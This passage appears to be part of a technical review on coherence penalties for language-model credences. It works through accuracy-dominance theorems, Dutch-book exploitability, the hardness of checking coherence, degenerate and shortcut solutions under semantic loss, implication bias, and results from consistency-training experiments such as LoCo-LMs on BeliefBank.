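Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score only by reporting their actual probability. For example, someone who assigns a statement a probability of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 when reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 when reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers this person's expected error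 from 0.48 to 0.47.

Their theorem has two parts:

- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores strictly better in every possible state.
- For a coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every possible state.

The proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance that matches the scoring rule, so the nearest coherent point depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic score, which is the usual cross-entropy loss, the coherent point nearest to (0.8, 0.6) is about (0.62, 0.38), compared with (0.60, 0.40) under squared distance.

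The theorem fails without a proper scoring rule. Under absolute error, the pair (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false, for a total of 2. The two scores of any coherent pair also total 2, so no coherent pair can score better in both cases.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, used accuracy dominance to argue for coherence. The Dutch book argument shows that incoherent people can lose money, but critics had objected that this has no bearing on whether their beliefs are true. Joyce proposed six conditions for any reasonable measure of accuracy. He argued that, under any measure that meets them, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that two of the conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Their dispute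 is about which measures a rational person must accept, so a researcher who has already chosen the Brier score can use the theorem without settling it.

### Why gradient descent may miss the projection

Coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. The pair (0.1, 0.9) is coherent, but if A is true its Brier score is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, about four times the 0.40 of the incoherent pair (0.8, 0.6). The theorem guarantees only that some coherent pairs beat (0.8, 0.6) in both states, namely those that give A a credence between about 0.553 and 0.632, or roughly 8 per cent of the line. The direct and betting penalties are zero along the whole line, so they can't distinguish these pairs from the rest. By the second part of the theorem, no coherent pair beats another in both states, so choosing among them requires evidence about A.

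The theorem also compares only a starting point with an endpoint, and gradient descent can reach a different one even in a very simple case. Suppose training adjusts the logits for the two questions independently, in tiny steps, to reduce the direct penalty P(A) + P(not A) − 1. The penalty depends equally on both credences, but a credence near 0 or 1 changes less when its logits change. The slopes P(1 − P) are 0.16 for A and 0.24 for its negation. Each slope determines both how far the logits move and how much that movement changes the credence, so the credence in "not A" initially falls (0.24/0.16)² = 2.25 times as fast as the credence in A.

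Solving for the full path gives an endpoint of about (0.64, 0.36). If A is true, the Brier score falls from 0.40 to 0.25, which is better than the projection's 0.32. If A is false, it rises from 0.80 to 0.83, so the guarantee no longer holds. In effect, training has favoured the answer that was initially more confident. That helps on average if confident answers tend to be right, which depends on the model and does not follow from the theorem.

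In a real model, all answers share weights, so the smallest weight change that makes the answers coherent might move both credences towards 0.5, or make a false statement and its consequences agree. To reach the projection, developers would have to compute it and train the model towards it, or add a loss term that measures accuracy directly.

### Imitating authors who disagree

Before any coherence training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words people wrote. Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that this objective produces incoherence even in a model that achieves it perfectly. The paper has not had external peer review, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

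Suppose half of a corpus comes from an author who always asserts A and half from one who always denies it. Each is internally consistent, but they tend to write in different styles. The first author uses style 1 in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of their texts, and the second uses style 2 in the same fraction of theirs, where ρ measures how strongly style correlates with authorship. If ρ = 0.6, each author uses their usual style in 80 per cent of their texts.

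By Bayes' rule, a perfect imitator given a question in style 1 predicts the first author's answer with probability 0.8. Its credence in A is therefore 0.8 in style 1 and 0.2 in style 2. Its answers are coherent within each style. In style 1, for example, it gives 0.2 to "not A". But a bettor can sell it a bet on A for 0.8 in style 1 and buy the same bet back for 0.2 in style 2. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.6 whether A is true or false.

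In general, the profit is ρ. Dragonevskiy states that exploitability is at least ρ, but selling one bet and buying another stakes two units. His definition limits the total stake to one, so the exploitability of this pair of bets is ρ/2, or 0.3 here.

Making the model larger doesn't remove the gap, because a model that imitates this corpus better comes closer to 0.8 and 0.2. The training loss scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the model's predictions about A across the two contexts.

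Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the imitator has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who wrote a text in this corpus and a good reasoner uses evidence. He replies that the two credences need to agree only when whoever deploys the model has declared the two phrasings equivalent. A user's choice of language or question format is not evidence about whether A is true, but the imitator treats it as evidence because its training included no information about which phrasings are equivalent. He therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between imitation, which the training loss rewards, and the work of an assistant, rather than as an error in Bayesian reasoning.

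The reply is partly convincing. The imitator's 0.8 is a good estimate of what an author writing in style 1 would assert, but the user wants to know about A. Dragonevskiy goes too far, though, in claiming that more data can't close the gap and that only a loss term comparing contexts can. If someone rewrote every text in both styles, style would no longer identify the author, ρ would be zero, and ordinary training would give 0.5 in both styles. Later training as a chat assistant may also reduce the effect of phrasing, so the size of the gap in deployed models has to be measured.

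Making the answers agree doesn't show which author is right, either. Projecting 0.8 and 0.2 onto equal credences gives 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the total squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 whether A is true or false. But suppose A is true and style 1, where the credence was 0.8, is the style of encyclopedias. The squared error in that style rises from 0.04 to 0.25, so users who ask in the more reliable style get worse answers.

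### Why full coherence is hard to check

Both theorems apply to a whole list of credences, and a long list is hard to check for coherence. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the problem of deciding whether any distribution over truth values gives a set of logical formulas their assigned probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that, by de Finetti's theorem, such a distribution exists exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

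Deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. First, a positive answer can be checked quickly, because if credences in K statements are coherent, some distribution over at most K + 1 states produces them. Second, the problem is at least as hard as any other whose positive answers can be checked quickly. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a one-line argument for this. If every probability is set to 1, the question becomes whether all the formulas can be true at once, which is the satisfiability problem. No known algorithm solves that problem in polynomial time.

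The linear program for the betting penalty doesn't avoid the difficulty, because its size grows with the number of possible states. Adding a manageable list of simple rules doesn't avoid it either. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) considers probabilities for all combinations of up to some fixed number of statements. It proves that no polynomial-size set of linear constraints can guarantee that these probabilities fit a single distribution, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

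Training usually relies on small groups of statements whose logical relations are known in advance. Dragonevskiy describes this as limiting the bettor to at most k statements at a time. For a fixed k, the number of groups grows polynomially with the length of the list. A list of 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A larger k reveals all the incoherence that a smaller k does, and possibly more. When k equals the length of the list, the check finds any incoherence there is.

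Checks on a few statements at a time miss contradictions that arise only from many statements together. Suppose five people sit at a round table, each on the red or the blue team. For each pair of neighbours, a model is certain that the two are on different teams. Any four of these five statements can be true together, so every check on four or fewer of them passes. The five can't all be true, because teams can't alternate around an odd number of seats. A bettor could sell the model a bet on each statement that pays 0.20 if the statement is true. Because the model is certain of each statement, it would pay 0.20 for each bet. The bettor would collect 1.00, pay out at most 0.80 and keep at least 0.20. With 101 people, only a check on all 101 statements finds the contradiction, and the guaranteed profit on bets sold for a total of 1.00 shrinks to about 0.01.

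Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found more incoherence in models' forecasts when the events had richer logical relations. Some increase is expected because, for fixed credences, each added relation rules out possible states, which can only help a bettor seeking a guaranteed profit against the model. Still, the finding means that a model's good results on simple pairs of events are weak evidence that its credences are coherent as a whole.

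Correcting only the small groups is still useful. Dragonevskiy shows that the projection proof also works for the larger set of credences that pass a partial check, because this set is convex and contains every possible state. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.6 chance of winning an election that only one can win. Projecting onto the credences in which no two candidates' chances total more than 1 gives 0.5 each, while full projection gives 1/3 each. If one of the three wins, the Brier score falls from 0.88 to 0.75 with the pairwise correction and to 0.67 with the full one. Dragonevskiy infers that a betting penalty doesn't conflict with accuracy "at the optimum". This again applies to the projection and not to training, and some of his training runs lost accuracy until he added an anchor, a loss term on statements of known truth value.

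He also concludes that because full coherence is hard to check, no agent with limited computing power can be coherent beyond some level. This doesn't follow, because the hardness result concerns credences that someone has already fixed. A program could start from a list of logically unrelated statements, declare them all false and work out the truth value of every compound statement. Its answers would be fully coherent and take little computation. Another program could store a hundred assignments of truth values and report the share in which a statement is true, which would give coherent credences between 0 and 1. Neither program needs any information about the world. The computational difficulty arises when the credences must also match separate evidence about each statement.

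## Which wrong answers satisfy the penalties

A coherence penalty compares a model's answers only with each other, not with the facts. Many sets of wrong answers therefore make the penalty small, and these sets are called degenerate solutions.

The table applies a penalty with two rules to three subjects. The first rule is the negation rule for "it is a bird", and the second is that "it is a bird" implies "it is an animal". Each cell gives the credence in "bird", then in "animal". The credence in "not a bird" is always one minus the credence in "bird".

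| Answers | Albatross | Salmon | Tulip | Direct penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to every statement | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2.94 |
| "No" to every premise | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" to every conclusion | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary but consistent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All truth values swapped | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | infinite |

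The betting penalty and the log-ratio loss are zero on the same rows as the direct penalty. Semantic loss follows the same pattern except on the row of 0.5s. That row is coherent, so the direct penalty is zero, but semantic loss is 0.98 per subject because only three of the eight combinations of truth values for "bird", "not a bird" and "animal" satisfy both rules.

Answers given with complete certainty satisfy every penalty as long as they are consistent. Each subject has three permitted combinations, so three subjects have 27 consistent sets of such answers, only one of which is true. A hundred subjects have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ such sets.

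Stricter rules remove some of these solutions but leave others like them. Giving 0.5 to everything fails once a rule covers three exclusive options, such as bird, fish and plant, because the credences then sum to 1.5. But a model could instead give 1/3 to "bird" and 2/3 to "animal" for every subject, whether it is an albatross or a tulip. These credences are coherent because "bird" is true in one of the three permitted combinations and "animal" is true in two.

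### Swapping true and false

Swapping all truth values replaces each credence p with 1 − p. For the negation rule, the violation |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| becomes |(1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(not A)) − 1|, which is the same number. A penalty built only from negation pairs therefore can't distinguish a model that is right about everything from one that is wrong about everything. Semantic loss also has the same value before and after the swap, so it can't distinguish them either.

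An implication requires P(A) ≤ P(B). After the swap, the requirement becomes 1 − P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B), or P(B) ≤ P(A). Both conditions hold only if the two credences are equal, so the swap fails whenever the premise is false and the conclusion is true, as with the salmon. If the credences before the swap are a less extreme 0.02 for "bird" and 0.98 for "animal", the swapped answers have a direct violation of 0.96 and a semantic loss of 3.23.

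Swapping "bird" and "animal" doesn't change the answers for the albatross or the tulip, because an albatross is both and a tulip is neither. If a training set contained only such subjects, the swapped answers would satisfy the penalties, however many implications the set included.

Conjunctions also break the symmetry. The credence in "A and B" should be no higher than the credence in A or in B, but after a swap it is no lower than either. The constraint that exactly one of three statements is true breaks it too, because swapping the labels leaves two true.

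### Reasoning shortcuts

Less drastic exchanges can satisfy even strict implications. Suppose a model treats every bird as a fish and every fish as a bird. The exchange still satisfies the rules that birds and fish are animals and that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

Research on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, calls this kind of error a reasoning shortcut. In these systems, a network typically recognises concepts in an input, and a logical program derives the answer from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes how such systems can reach high accuracy using concepts with unintended meanings, and concludes that the problem is difficult to deal with.

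*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) gives an example that uses pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each training example gives the network two pictures and their sum, but not the individual digits. The four sums in the training data are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how to read 0 and 1. The last two don't determine how to read 2, 3 and 4, because a network also gets 5 and 6 if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or if it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. A network with either wrong reading gets the same perfect training score as one that reads the digits correctly, but it would fail on 3 + 4.

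Takemura and Inoue distinguish such confusions from cases where a network satisfies "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. In those cases the network never uses the rule, so a designer can try to make it apply more often. In the digit example, the network uses every rule, but the rules allow more than one reading.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, four symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The only rules are that the first and last symbols sum to 3 and that the middle two sum to 3. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. Revealing that the second symbol means 1 fixes the third as 2 and leaves two assignments, since the outer symbols can be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. (The paper's figure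 is four, which is correct only if symbols may share a digit.) Each pair needs its own label because no rule links the two pairs.

A natural test for shortcuts is to swap two meanings and check whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every such swap must break the rules if they are to determine a unique reading, but that this condition is not sufficient. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping any two meanings breaks the rules about what beats what, but replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock preserves them all. In general, deciding whether rules leave only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

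These results assume that a system applies one reading everywhere. A language model can instead treat an albatross as a fish and a penguin as a bird. A single label can therefore rule out a consistent swap of "bird" and "fish" without settling the answers about other species. But a language model starts with much of the right reading from its earlier training, whereas the networks in these examples start with none.

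### Semantic loss and honest uncertainty

Semantic loss penalises the solution with 0.5 everywhere, but also penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to "not A", which is coherent. Under the independence that semantic loss assumes, the probability that exactly one statement is true is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the loss is −log 0.58 = 0.54. The direct and betting penalties are both zero.

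The derivatives of the loss are −0.69 for A and 0.69 for its negation, so gradient descent moves the credences towards 1 and 0. If 70 per cent of statements like A are true, this makes the model less accurate. Its expected squared error per statement rises from 0.21 at a credence of 0.7 to 0.30 at a credence of 1.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem uses the concept of an implicant, a choice of truth values for some of the statements that guarantees the constraint whatever the others are. For "if it is a bird, it is an animal", "it is not a bird" is an implicant, and so is "it is an animal". The theorem states that an independent distribution minimises semantic loss if and only if it is certain about some statements and their truth values form an implicant.

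The loss reaches its minimum of zero only if every combination of truth values with positive probability obeys the constraint. A statement with a credence strictly between 0 and 1 has a positive probability of being true and of being false. If the statements are independent, every combination of truth values for the uncertain statements also has positive probability. These combinations can all obey the constraint only if the truth values of the certain statements already guarantee it.

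For the bird rule, the loss is therefore zero only if "bird" has credence 0 or "animal" has credence 1. These are the two solutions from the table, "no" to the premise and "yes" to the conclusion. Credences of 0.5 for "bird" and 0.8 for "animal" are coherent, but their loss is 0.11.

For a statement A and its negation, semantic loss has minima only at credences of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every path between them passes through a point with a loss of at least 0.69, the value at (0.5, 0.5). If A is true and the model starts at (0.3, 0.7), semantic loss moves it towards (0, 1), away from the truth. The direct penalty is zero for every coherent pair, so it doesn't oppose another loss term that moves the credences towards the right answer.

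A term that rewards uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. The 2024 paper tests one on a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on, which allows three states. With independent credences, the term favoured the state with both lamps off. At a weight of 0.1, it also left a probability of 0.023 on the forbidden state. The Łukasiewicz loss has no such bias here, because it is minimal whenever the two credences sum to at most 1. (The paper prints 0.5, but its formula gives 1.)

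### The dispute over negative examples

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias comes from a non-standard definition of semantic loss. They argue that the full loss is −log P(constraint) on positive examples, which obey the constraint, and −log(1 − P(constraint)) on negative examples, which violate it, and that the 2024 analysis drops the term for negative examples.

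They tested this with the traffic light, using MNIST pictures of a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one. One network read the red lamp and another read the green. The training labels showed only whether the pair obeyed the rule, not whether each lamp was lit. When trained on pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it, the networks learned to read the lamps almost perfectly. When trained only on pairs that obeyed it, they classified every picture as "off", even when both lamps were on.

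A second paper by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), points out that this test has no reasoning shortcut. Only one state violates the rule, so both lamps are on in every negative example. The networks can learn what a lit lamp looks like from these examples and learn the rest from the positive ones.

They therefore used a task where neither label reveals the digits. The network receives two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and is trained only on whether the digits differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 never changes the answer. All 20 training runs solved the task, but 11 learned the swapped reading.

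An independent model can't represent uncertainty between the two readings without failing the task. It would have to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, so the probability that the digits differ would be only 0.5 for every pair. A model that assigns probabilities to whole pairs can give 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0", and it learned to do so when trained with a loss designed for this purpose.

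The complaint about the definition is weak, because the formula Xu and colleagues published in 2018 has no term for negative examples. But Faronius and Dos Martires are right that negative examples can remove the bias if they carry enough information.

Coherence training for language models can't use this remedy because its rules have no exceptions. For example, there is no bird that isn't an animal to show the model. The loss for such a rule is the one-sided version that the theorem covers.

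Another point in the reply does carry over. When semantic loss is one of several terms in the loss, the theorem describes the minima of that term, not of the total loss. With enough labelled facts, or a small enough weight on the semantic term, a model can remain uncertain. The theorem then shows which way the semantic term pushes the model, but not where training ends.

The 11 swapped runs out of 20 are also a poor guide to how often a language model would go wrong. The digit networks started with no knowledge of which reading was right, so the one they learned was largely a matter of chance. A model that already gives 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" is unlikely to swap all its answers. The more realistic risk is that semantic loss makes it more confident in its existing mistakes.

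The answers are independent because the model is asked about A and "not A" in separate conversations. If it answered both questions in one text, it could give probability 0.7 to "yes, no" and 0.3 to "no, yes". Both pairs obey the rule, so the model would always obey it while remaining unsure about A. Training might still not preserve that uncertainty. In 2024 simulations by van Krieken and colleagues, models that could represent any joint distribution still tended to end up close to a single state.

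### Implication bias

A violated implication can be repaired in more than one way. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) discusses an agent that breaks the rule "all ravens are black" by reporting a raven that isn't black. The object might actually be a black raven, a black object of another kind, or something that is neither black nor a raven. All three satisfy the rule, but gradient descent favours some repairs over others.

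Let a be the credence in the premise and b the credence in the conclusion. The semantic loss is L = −log(1 − a(1 − b)), and its derivatives are

∂L/∂a = (1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b)) and ∂L/∂b = −a / (1 − a(1 − b)).

The derivative with respect to the premise's credence is never negative and the one with respect to the conclusion's is never positive, so training lowers credence in the premise and raises credence in the conclusion. The premise's derivative is larger in magnitude when 1 − b > a, or equivalently when the two credences sum to less than one. The table gives three cases.

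| P(bird), P(animal) | Loss | Derivative for "bird" | Derivative for "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.54 | −1.15 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 1.27 | 2.86 | −3.21 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

With credences of 0.6 in "bird" and 0.2 in "animal", the loss pushes harder towards disbelieving the premise than towards believing the conclusion. The difference grows when training acts on the logits. Multiplying each derivative by the slope P(1 − P) gives 0.37 for "bird" and 0.18 for "animal", a ratio of two to one (in general, (1 − a)/b). One direct step of size 1 on the logits would lower the credence in "bird" from 0.60 to 0.51 and raise that in "animal" only from 0.20 to 0.23.

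The third case is already coherent, so the direct penalty has no gradient there, but the loss still lowers the credence for "bird". Most subjects in a training set aren't birds, so these small reductions add up, and through the shared weights they can also lower the credence for actual birds.

In *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He, Dai and Li (2022) use the term "implication bias" for the tendency to satisfy a rule by denying its premise. They define a loss as having this bias if raising a low credence in the premise can make the rule less true. This definition is broad enough to cover the Łukasiewicz implication, and therefore the direct penalty, even though that penalty does not change credences that are already coherent.

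Their case study used objects of four colours and four shapes, in which every blue object is a circle and every circle is blue. A small network received labels for shapes but not colours, along with one rule, either "blue implies circle" or "circle implies blue". The rule's degree of truth was 1 − a + ab, which equals the expression 1 − a(1 − b) in semantic loss. The network predicted the colours correctly at the start, but after training it classified nothing as blue. With one of the rules, it also got shapes wrong despite having labels for them.

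Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the same failure with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all pictures of a 6 and replaced them with the rule that if a picture turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. Existing methods satisfied the rule by not recognising any upside-down picture as a 9. The rule can be satisfied either by denying the premise or by accepting the conclusion. Their method assigns a weight to each option and learns the weights during training. It reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, comparable to training with all labels. The network still had labels for real 9s, which gave it independent evidence that the premise was sometimes true.

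He and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which gives less weight to examples with a low loss. One version ignores all losses below a threshold. Another squares each loss, which multiplies its gradient by twice the loss. For the semantic losses in the table, squaring multiplies the gradient by 1.31 for the violated pair (0.6, 0.2) but by only 0.17 for the coherent pair (0.1, 0.2). This reduces the influence of irrelevant subjects but doesn't change the balance within an example, so at 0.6 and 0.2 the ratio of the derivatives is still 1.54 to 1.15.

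The benefit depended strongly on the rules. In one task, each example consisted of four photographs whose categories stood for digits in an addition, such as 1 + 5 = 06. These rules are informative because the first two digits determine the other two. With one labelled photograph per category, accuracy was 19.0 per cent for the uncorrected fuzzy loss, 67.9 per cent for semantic loss and 85.8 per cent for the threshold version.

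Another task used rules such as "a shark is a fish", which are closer to those in language-model experiments. With ten labelled pictures per class, the threshold version reached 45.6 per cent accuracy, against 45.2 per cent with no rules. The uncorrected fuzzy loss and semantic loss did slightly worse than no rules, at 44.5 and 43.1 per cent. Removing the bias kept the rules from lowering accuracy here, but they raised it by only 0.4 percentage points.

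Lowering the probability of the premise isn't always a mistake. A randomly chosen subject is more likely not to be a bird, so lowering the probability of "it is a bird" is often the right correction. It is a mistake for the less common subjects for which the premise is true, and those are also the subjects where the model could learn something about the conclusion from the rule.

### What additional terms can remove

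Developers can add a negation constraint, an anchor on known facts or a confidence term to the implication rules. A confidence term penalises credences near 0.5, for example by adding the smaller of p and 1 − p to the loss. This rules out the solution that assigns 0.5 to every statement, but it also penalises justified uncertainty, as semantic loss does.

An anchor for an implication is useful if it labels the premise true or the conclusion false. Since every bird is an animal, labelling "an albatross is a bird" true means that "an albatross is an animal" must also be true, and labelling "a tulip is an animal" false means that "a tulip is a bird" must also be false. But labelling "a salmon is an animal" true doesn't settle whether a salmon is a bird, and labelling "a salmon is a bird" false doesn't settle whether it is an animal.

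In neurosymbolic systems, the equivalent of an anchor is a label for the concept itself. Van Krieken and colleagues describe such labels as the most reliable way to find the intended reading, but a costly one. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limitations of these labels. Because a language model uses shared weights for different statements, an anchor can also affect statements that don't follow logically from the labelled facts. Only experiments can show whether that effect is correct.

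The table shows which term gives each degenerate solution a positive loss and, where that term is an anchor, which label it requires. Even with anchors, a model could learn the labelled facts and keep giving degenerate answers to questions whose answers don't follow from those facts.

| Degenerate solution | Negation constraint | Confidence term | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to every statement | No | Yes | Any labelled fact |
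| The same certain answer to every question, including negations | Yes | No | A fact with the opposite answer |
| "No" to every premise and "yes" to its negation | No | No | A true premise |
| "Yes" to every conclusion and "no" to its negation | No | No | A false conclusion |
| All truth values swapped | No, but a strict implication does | No | Any labelled fact |
| Arbitrary but consistent certain answers | No | No | A fact that the answers get wrong, or one that settles such a fact |

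## Training experiments with known facts and rules

Developers can train a model on known facts and logical rules at the same time. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari did this with several language models, which became much more accurate about simple facts. However, their loss contains the truth values of known facts as well as the rules, so the improvement doesn't show that coherence made the models more accurate. Two older studies of smaller models had the same problem.

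### Early experiments with logic losses

Li, Gupta and colleagues trained BERT on labelled sentence pairs and added losses for two kinds of rule. The symmetry rule requires that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. The transitivity rules cover triples such as the one about John's train to Berlin. Without these losses, about 60 per cent of the pairs that BERT labelled as contradictions got a different label when the two sentences were swapped.

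In one run, the losses reduced symmetry violations among 100,000 unlabelled pairs from 16,091 to 1,302. Accuracy hardly changed on two labelled test sets, going from 90.3 to 90.2 per cent on one and from 84.0 to 84.2 per cent on the other.

Some of the violations disappeared because the model stopped making the predictions that trigger the rules. Among the same pairs, predicted contradictions fell from 18,679 to 4,685, while "neutral" became much more common. Violations of the rule in the Berlin example fell from 1.8 to 0.2 per cent of all triples, but only from 49.6 to 46.5 per cent of the triples where the model predicted both premises. The pairs were random image captions on the same topic, so "neutral" was probably often correct, but nobody had labelled them. Without any labelled examples, the model could minimise the losses simply by predicting "neutral" for every pair.

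Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used logic in two ways in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* and measured the effect of each separately. First, they used rules to create new labelled questions. For example, if the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, then the answer to "Where does the sun appear smaller?" is "Earth". Second, they added a loss for contradictions between the model's answers to the original and new questions. The table gives their results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three question-answering datasets. Each cell shows the score on development data, followed by the percentage of examples where the model's answers violated the rules.

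| Training | WIQA | QuaRel | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 74.9, 12.0 | 81.1, 19.2 | 75.5, 65.2 |
| With new labelled questions | 76.3, 6.0 | 84.5, 13.3 | 78.0, 6.3 |
| With new questions and the loss | 77.0, 5.8 | 85.1, 10.3 | 76.9, 7.2 |

The new labels account for most of the improvement. The consistency loss added 0.7 and 0.6 points on the first two datasets and subtracted 1.1 points on the third. On WIQA, which already contained some related questions, adding the loss without any new questions raised accuracy from 74.9 to 75.8 per cent. A consistency loss can help a little, but a study that adds labels and a loss together can't show how much each contributes.

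### BeliefBank and the external solver

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) call their trained models LoCo-LMs. Most of their experiments use *BeliefBank* (2021), a dataset of simple facts and rules about animals, plants and objects. Its facts include "an albatross is a bird" (true) and "a computer is a bird" (false), and its rules have the form "if something is a bird, it is an animal". Some rules have negative conclusions, such as "if something is an animal, it is not a virus".

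The training set has 1,072 facts about seven subjects, including an albatross, an ape and a daffodil. The test set has 12,636 facts about 85 other subjects, mostly animals. Applying the 2,224 general rules to the training subjects produces 14,005 specific rules. The researchers divided the training facts into 796 that can serve as premises and 276 that appear only as conclusions. They wanted to know whether a model trained on the premises and the rules would also get the conclusions right.

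About 10 per cent of the statements are true, so a model could be right about 90 per cent of the time by always answering "no". The researchers therefore measured factual accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true statements that receive a "yes". Always answering "no" scores 0, and always answering "yes" scores about 0.18.

Their first model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. For comparison they used ConCoRD, a method that corrects answers without changing the model. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, describe how it works:

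1. The question-answering model gives each answer a probability.
2. A second model estimates which answers entail or contradict each other.
3. A solver picks the combination of answers with the highest score. Each "yes" multiplies the score by its odds, and each violated relation multiplies it by one minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

Suppose the first model gives 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.2 to "an albatross is an animal", and the second model is 95 per cent confident that the first statement entails the other. With both parts weighted equally, answering "yes" to both scores 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Keeping the contradictory answers, "yes" to "bird" and "no" to "animal", scores 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and answering "no" to both scores 1. The solver therefore changes the "animal" answer to "yes" rather than the "bird" answer to "no", because the first model was more confident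 about "bird".

ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914. It also raised implication self-consistency, the share of rules the model's answers satisfy among those whose premise it labels true, from 0.835 to 0.920. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with the dataset's own rules, self-consistency rose further, to 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862. The model that estimates the relations may contribute knowledge that the list of rules lacks. If so, the gain to 0.914 isn't purely an effect of coherence.

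The solver was also subject to the implication bias described in the previous section. If a true premise has many conclusions and the model wrongly rejects a few of them, the highest-scoring combination can be one that rejects the premise too. Mitchell and colleagues changed the scoring to favour combinations where both premise and conclusion are true, which consistently improved the results.

### Results with Macaw

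The table gives the results on the test subjects. "Ordinary" training uses cross-entropy on the labelled facts, and "semantic" training uses the semantic loss. The last three pairs of rows use random samples of all the training facts, with approximate numbers calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Training facts | Method | F1, premises | F1, conclusions | F1, all | Implication self-consistency |
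|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Macaw-Large | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None | ConCoRD | | | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 796 premises | Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 796 premises | Semantic | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all (54) | Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all (54) | Semantic | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all (107) | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
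| 10% of all (107) | Semantic | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all (804) | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all (804) | Semantic | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the premise facts, semantic training reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD and 0.03 for ordinary training. In their workshop version, Calanzone and colleagues attribute the 0.03 to the shortage of true facts, which taught the model to call almost any statement false. Ordinary training also gave the model no information about the conclusions.

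The score depended heavily on which facts were used for training. Ordinary training on about 54 random facts scored 0.72, compared with 0.03 for 796 premise facts. This is probably because a random sample contains more true examples. Most true facts seem to be among the conclusions, since the overall F1 scores are much closer to the scores for conclusions than to those for premises.

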